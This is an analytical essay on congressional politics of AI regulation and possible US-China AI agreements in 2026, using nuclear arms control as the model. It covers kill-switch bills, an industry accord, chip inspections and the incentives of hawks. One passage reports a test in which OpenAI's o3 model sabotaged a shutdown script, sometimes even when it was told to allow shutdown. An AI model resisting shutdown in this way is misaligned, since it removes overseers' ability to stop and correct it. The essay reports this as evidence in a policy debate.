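| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make developers keep a way to shut systems down | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports, and let the government halt dangerous development | Under revision |
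| AI Emergency Button Act, September 2026 | John Kennedy of Louisiana (R) | Require a kill switch in advanced models | Blocked in the Senate |

John Kennedy's failure is weak evidence of what most senators think, because he asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that the rule would cover harmless uses of AI, such as software that checks prescriptions. He offered to support a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, although in 2013 he had tried to cut the staff funding of the Senate's bipartisan arms control group. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, as Belmore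 (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, spent September negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. By the end of the month the talks were "at a standstill," according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that they had not agreed on a text.

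### What the FRONTIER Act offered Republicans

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of bargaining. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft covering topics from AI research to teacher training. They then divided it among the committees responsible. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but none had reached the House floor.

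The safety rules went into a separate bill. Outside organizations would review how companies manage severe risks, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In return, the original draft would have exempted companies for three years from state laws on how developers build AI. This was a kind of concession to win support, though it benefited industry rather than defense.

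After Democrats won the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only the weaker state laws. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan might go ahead without him. She needs Republican votes less in the new House, but the bill would lose its main Republican specialist before it reached the Senate, where Republican votes will still matter.

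Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, is another possible endorser. He chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, which gives him some access to secret information. *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, from Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, describes a letter he sent the administration with Maria Cantwell of Washington State. A November 17 letter published by the same committee, apparently theirs, warned that AI was finding weaknesses in software faster than organizations could fix them, and that some American banks could not tell whether an AI agent in a customer's account was working for the customer. The letter asked the government to bring companies and agencies together and spread defensive AI tools. This hawkish response to misuse doesn't require any limit on what American companies build.

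### Trump's "morally binding" accord

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Two days later Trump called it a "hoax" that AI would take over and destroy the world, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," as quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was less qualified than the companies to write the rules. That week ten House members, including the Republicans Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, asked congressional leaders to act immediately, but the House recessed until after the elections.

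Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy," WLRN reported. According to the theory of the biased adviser, such a call should make them believable, because they seem to be arguing against their own interest. Hawley had a better reason for doubt. He said the same executives supported proposals that would exempt them from antitrust law and let them help write the regulations. If the rules might protect the leading companies from competitors, their request for rules is weaker evidence of danger. Retired officers and officials with no money in the industry don't have this conflict of interest, but they know less about the technology.

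On September 29, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists four commitments:

1. Each company will monitor what its models can do, including in cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and will keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
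3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the results and see that someone fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court. The signers conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting without signing. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference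 for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Still, within fifteen days Trump had gone from calling the danger a hoax to endorsing outside audits. The executives' appeal and the hacking incidents probably influenced him more than any hawk did. He did not accept a limit on development. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," so the official term for all AI became the name of the technology that Mullen had wanted to prohibit.

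On October 4 Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring, so its findings are due around the start of February 2027.

### Chips and voters

Export controls gained support that autumn because of a spy scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On November 19 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. The department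 had just tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, and it soon added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies.

Members of both parties then tried to attach chip controls to the annual defense bill, which is also how Nunn and Les Aspin first tried to get money for Soviet disarmament. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the idea. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which goes further than Hendrycks thought wise.

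Ball and Buchanan had asked for tighter export controls in a May op-ed, but the scandal explains the timing much better. People also expect hawks to vote for these controls, so their votes give colleagues no particular reason to believe that AI itself is dangerous.

Voters may have influenced legislators more than the people warning them about AI did. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on how they voted, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. Voters can notice a higher electric bill more easily than a loss of control over AI, and senators did not need retired military officers to explain the issue to them.

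Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Most legislation needs 60 votes, so even a united party will have to win over at least four Republicans, and overriding a Trump veto would take eleven if all 100 senators voted. Some Republicans have already backed proposals to slow AI down, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, asks for more than any other senator. He wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty between Trump and Xi. In September he cited Ronald Reagan's agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). But Sanders is a dove, and few Republicans follow his lead.

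Cruz would be a more persuasive endorser, because he has favored light regulation of AI and wants to stay ahead of China. In November he said he hoped both parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He had not yet endorsed a bill to address that risk.

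## Could AI agreements win cross-party support the same way?

A safety bill of the kind Ted Cruz was discussing would bind only American companies. An agreement with China would also bind a rival, so senators would again have to decide whether they could trust the rival. Six conditions helped nuclear agreements in Congress. In late 2026, AI meets five of them partly at best and does not meet the other, a shortage of lobbyists.

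| Condition | In the nuclear cases | For AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An endorser with inside knowledge | Nunn, Lugar and the Joint Chiefs saw secret intelligence on Soviet forces | AI companies know most about the systems, and few senators have comparable knowledge |
| A danger senators accept as real | Nobody doubted what a warhead could do | Many accept the danger of misuse, but they disagree about loss of control |
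| A way to check compliance | Satellites and inspectors could count missiles | Plausible for large training runs, very hard for military use |
| A side payment hawks value | Weapons the treaty did not limit | Several candidates, some of which would add to the danger |
| Few organized interests | A few lobbies, mostly ideological | Wealthy companies and investors |
| A negotiation to observe | Formal talks, often lasting years | A dialogue that began in September 2026 |

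These conditions helped but were not necessary. The Nunn-Lugar program passed without any formal negotiation for senators to observe. SALT II had most of the six conditions but never reached a vote.

### A promise nobody wrote down

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions." The second commitment is narrower because it covers only major actions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains either commitment. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should guard against AI's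 safety risks and keep it under human control.

The official dialogue has produced a little more. Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round in September, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The Taiwanese news site UDN later gave the date as November 27 in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The meeting had not yet taken place as of November 24, according to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). We have no confirmation that it took place.

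The channel would be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid and Beijing mistook it for an attack. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster also wants reporting deadlines, and consequences for a government that fails to report (Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to report incidents.

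In 1985 the Senate's observers mattered to American negotiators because a treaty would need 67 Senate votes. Bessent's team needs no Senate votes for the AI dialogue, which it is preparing within the framework of the trade talks. The Armed Services Committee, where many hawks sit, does not oversee the Treasury.

The link with trade also makes Trump's signature less informative, because it gives him another reason to sign. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A senator could reasonably wonder whether the president had accepted weaker AI terms to sell more crops.

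Specialists do not expect much more soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He adds that Trump can more easily approve any talks because he is confident in the American lead.

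### Who knows enough to vouch for a deal?

In the model by Kreps and colleagues, the endorser's only secret knowledge is whether the rival will comply. Everyone already agrees on what the treaty is worth if it does. An AI endorser would also have to judge whether the systems are dangerous enough to need an agreement. Intelligence agencies are best placed to judge compliance, and AI companies to judge the danger. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) similarly argue that developers, governments and security experts each have only part of the relevant information, and that no permanent forum brings them together.

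Congress could reduce this problem fairly easily. Under the September accord, outside auditors report to a committee of each company's board. If members of the Intelligence and Armed Services committees received the same reports, a few senators would know something about both the rival and the technology.

An endorser who says an agreement is safe won't win over a senator who sees no need for one, and the danger of AI is harder to describe than the nuclear danger was in 1991, when Sam Nunn could ask colleagues to picture Yugoslavia with thousands of nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. This year's hacking incidents have helped people imagine an AI system breaking into computers, but not one that nobody can stop. Trump calls the technology "almost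 completely good."

### What inspectors could count

Training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, in data centers that use a great deal of electricity. Chips and buildings are physical objects, so inspectors could count them. A system for checking a limit on training might work like this:

1. Each country declares its large data centers and the chips in them.
2. The chips keep a record of their work that the owner cannot secretly change.
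3. Inspectors pick chips at random and compare the records with the training the country has declared.

Random checks are surprisingly powerful. Suppose a country secretly uses 2 percent of its declared chips for forbidden training. If inspectors check 150 chips, the chance that they find at least one of those is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95 percent, and it is about the same whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or a million.

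But this only catches cheating on declared chips. A country could use smuggled chips, or ones it made and never reported, in a hidden building. Better methods may also let developers train a dangerous model with fewer chips, so a limit that is strict today could be loose in three years. And the second step depends on a record that both governments trust, even though most of the chips would be designed by American or, increasingly, Chinese companies.

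The promise Bessent described is much harder to check. Software that recommends a target to an officer can be almost identical to software that fires by itself, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Incident reporting would be easier to check, but only in part. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital may notice, so Beijing might learn that Washington had failed to report it. Neither side could detect an incident that stayed inside the other's laboratories.

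### The case for refusing

Hawkish opponents think it is a mistake even to look for ways to verify AI agreements. Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, say in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that Beijing wants AI agreements for two reasons.

Defense hawks' first concern is that China intends to cheat. They expect American companies to mostly obey a treaty, because American law generally enforces treaties the United States has joined, but they expect the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies don't. They think China has cheated on trade agreements for years, and that Germany cheated on the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union on nuclear treaties.

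The second is that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them. If everyone else slows down, it can catch up.

They also argue, as Jake Sullivan does, that AI is harder to count than missiles and has many more uses. A model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a fraudulent email or designing a protein with "no inspectable change in inventory." International cooperation may also spread the technology it is supposed to control. Starting in the 1950s, Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program shared nuclear technology for peaceful use, and some of the equipment and trained people ended up in weapons programs.

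They would rather deny China the things it needs, including chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing and skilled workers. They cite estimates that Western control of these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Meanwhile America should go "as quickly as possible." (They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the middle of the article, which contains the arguments about inspection and chip supply.)

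Dodge and Hochberg have good reason to worry about cheating. After joining the 1972 ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program to make them. But that treaty had no inspections, so the example is mostly evidence against agreements that rely on trust, like the one in Shenzhen. Dodge and Hochberg also acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to act. Better inspections would not have helped in that case, so an AI agreement would need both inspections and a penalty that governments were ready to use.

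Washington could punish China for cheating on an agreement by tightening its control over chips. If that control will be much weaker in five to ten years, that is a reason to negotiate soon as well as a reason to refuse to negotiate.

The objection that an agreement would let the follower catch up applies only to some types of agreement. Even if both countries obeyed a limit on the size of models, the leader would have to stop first, and the follower could keep going until it reached the same limit. American hawks have good reason to dislike that. Sharing safety tests or reporting incidents wouldn't have this effect.

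Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power can't be inspected or limited, but they also want to control chips so tightly that the rules cover those "already in the wild." If officials can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they have much of what they would need to check an agreement. Otherwise, China will get the chips anyway. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that imperfect chip controls still slow China, whereas imperfect inspection could leave America as the only side obeying an agreement. That is a fair distinction, but it is a much weaker claim than saying inspection is impossible.

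They have less to say about loss of control. They describe a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that, in layman's terms, AI systems are developing "a mind of their own," and that controlling the spread of AI is extremely important. Keeping chips from China might slow that spread, but it wouldn't help control a system like this in an American data center.

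### Restraint before there is a weapon

Shaw and colleagues agree with Dodge and Hochberg that AI fits poorly with treaties that define, limit and monitor a capability. They conclude that governments should start earlier, with "anticipatory arms control", which means restraint before armies are using a technology or it takes forms that are hard to restrict.

In April 2026 their institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gathered more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, weapons laboratories and universities at Asilomar, California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. After the 2026 meeting the organizers published seven principles. One would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, and another would require AI developers to help govern risks in advance. Several leading AI companies and some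 governments have endorsed continuing the process, and the organizers plan a second conference for April 2027.

This approach concentrates on the nuclear and biological uses of AI, where physical obstacles remain. Even with an excellent AI model, someone building a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, precise machining and a way to deliver the weapon. Biological weapons present fewer obstacles, and laboratories that let remote users run experiments may remove some of them. Shaw and colleagues also expect AI to help inspectors by spotting changes in satellite images or suspicious patterns in orders for biological materials.

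The principles are not legally binding, and Dodge and Hochberg would presumably say that only Western companies will follow them. But an American company loses no ground to China by stopping its model from helping terrorists make a virus, so hawks can support that rule even if Chinese companies ignore it. They have more reason to object to a rule that makes the company delay its most powerful model while a Chinese rival releases one.

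Voluntary principles also don't need the 67 Senate votes that a treaty does. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's members could not agree on a final document at their 2026 conference, and negotiators had already removed every mention of AI from the draft. A voluntary process can move faster, but it can't require a reluctant company or government to do anything.

### An industry with money on both sides

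The model by Kreps and colleagues leaves out interest groups, an omission that is harder to justify for AI than for warheads. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Both groups were preparing for the midterm elections.

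Donors' money can make a senator vote against an agreement he believes is safe. In the model, a senator who expects to lose by angering donors has the same incentive to vote no as one who gains from the president's defeat, and if he has enough to lose, no endorser can win his vote.

Companies also know more than the president does about their own systems, and they can share that knowledge with Congress. A president negotiating over warheads had no such competing source of information. The industry seems to influence Trump himself, too. After Shenzhen, he said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value," according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026).

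An organized industry can also help an agreement, as chemical companies did in 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricted trade in some chemicals with non-members, so American firms stood to lose sales if the Senate rejected it. An AI agreement could similarly give members easier access to chips or to each other's markets. If it covered both the United States and China, it would also remove one objection from companies that oppose American rules because Chinese competitors wouldn't have to follow them.

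### What would a hawk want in return?

Trump will be president until January 2029 if he serves out his term. An agreement before then has better political prospects than it appears to, because the Senate has usually approved Republican presidents' treaties easily. If every Democrat in the new Senate voted yes, a treaty would need eleven Republicans, and Trump could probably win them over without conceding much.

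A Democratic successor would have a harder time. Suppose that in 2029 he and Xi agree that neither country will use more than 600,000 advanced chips to train frontier models, when each has been using a million. (These numbers are invented.) A hawkish Republican on the Armed Services Committee, whose opinion several colleagues trust, will endorse the treaty if he gets something for it. He might ask for any of these:

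- **Military AI.** He wants a Pentagon program with 300,000 chips that the treaty does not limit. This resembles the bomber and submarine that Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs. But China would demand the same exemption. The two countries together would then use 1.8 million chips instead of 1.2 million, compared with 2 million before the treaty. Three-quarters of the reduction would be gone.
- **Chip controls.** He wants a permanent ban on selling advanced chips to China. This would not add to American AI, but China might refuse the whole treaty. Beijing already objected when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some chips on November 16 (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The ban would also encourage China to make more of its own chips, which inspectors would find harder to track.
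- **Data center security.** He wants money and rules to keep spies from stealing models. The limit stays at 600,000, and the treaty works better, because a stolen model could end up with somebody it doesn't cover.

Better security is the best of these bargains for someone who wants restraint. But a hawk would gain less from it, because a president who wanted the treaty would probably want better security anyway. Tighter security could also make inspections harder, since sites protected against spies may have to admit Chinese inspectors.

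Side payments suited nuclear arms control better than they suit military AI. Obama could pay to replace old missiles without raising the limit of 1,550 warheads. A missile does one job, but a powerful model that the Pentagon trains to plan operations may also be good at hacking or at building better models. An exemption for one purpose can therefore bring back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

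### "Whoever wins SI wins"

Security arguments can also persuade people to race. Bessent described Chinese AI models as dangerous and said the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Frudd reports that Trump told reporters "whoever wins SI wins," using his government's new name for AI. Both men made these remarks during the same days that they announced the agreement on human control.

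Someone who believes Trump's sentence will be much harder to persuade. In the formula that Kreps and colleagues use, a country that spends less than its rival falls behind gradually. When the rival cheated in the worked example, keeping its effort at 0.25 against America's 0.16, the American share fell only to 0.39. If the winner takes nearly everything, a small gap matters more. One way to represent this is to raise each side's effort to the fourth power, so the American share becomes

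0.16⁴ / (0.16⁴ + 0.25⁴) ≈ 0.14

The pivotal senator would now need to be 83 percent confident that the rival would comply, up from 45 percent. The fourth power is arbitrary, but any power above one raises the confidence required.

Nuclear hawks seldom faced this problem so severely. By the 1970s each side could destroy the other regardless of who built the next hundred warheads, so falling slightly behind was rarely decisive. An advocate who warns senators that superintelligence will give its owner unlimited power is in effect telling them that being cheated would be disastrous. He would do better to stress dangers that threaten both countries even if one is far ahead, such as a virus made by terrorists or an AI system that escapes its makers' control.

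### What Congress could copy

The Senate could appoint observers to the US-China dialogue without creating a new body. The National Security Working Group already covers export controls. Party leaders could add AI to its remit and perhaps appoint some members of the Finance Committee to it, since the Treasury is in charge of the dialogue. Senators have suggested related ideas, including the study committee Rand Paul offered to support and a select committee on AI another senator proposed in November.

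The timing resembles 1985, because the two governments are still working out what to discuss. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. Senators who watched the talks from the beginning would learn what China was willing to do, and could warn negotiators which terms would fail at home.

Senators observing an AI dialogue would have less influence than the original arms control observers unless the dialogue needed something from Congress, such as money for inspections or a law requiring companies to report incidents. Without an upcoming vote, a busy senator has little reason to attend, and a hostile one could still use the briefings to collect objections, as Jon Kyl apparently did with New START.

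Cooperative Threat Reduction is harder to imitate. In 1991 Moscow wanted to scrap thousands of weapons but lacked the money, whereas China has money and wants to keep its AI. Washington and Beijing could jointly fund research on keeping AI systems under control, but many hawks would object that better control makes a system more useful to its owner, including the Chinese army. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission, which suggests it might oppose joint AI research too.

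The Nunn-Lugar program's newer work offers a better model. It helps partner governments secure dangerous pathogens, which will become more urgent if AI helps people design new ones. Congress could pay for partners to check who is ordering risky genetic material or renting time in laboratories they can operate remotely. These checks wouldn't need China's consent, and members who doubt that AI will ever escape human control could still vote for them. But supporters would have to persuade Congress to fund them every year, as Nunn and Lugar did.
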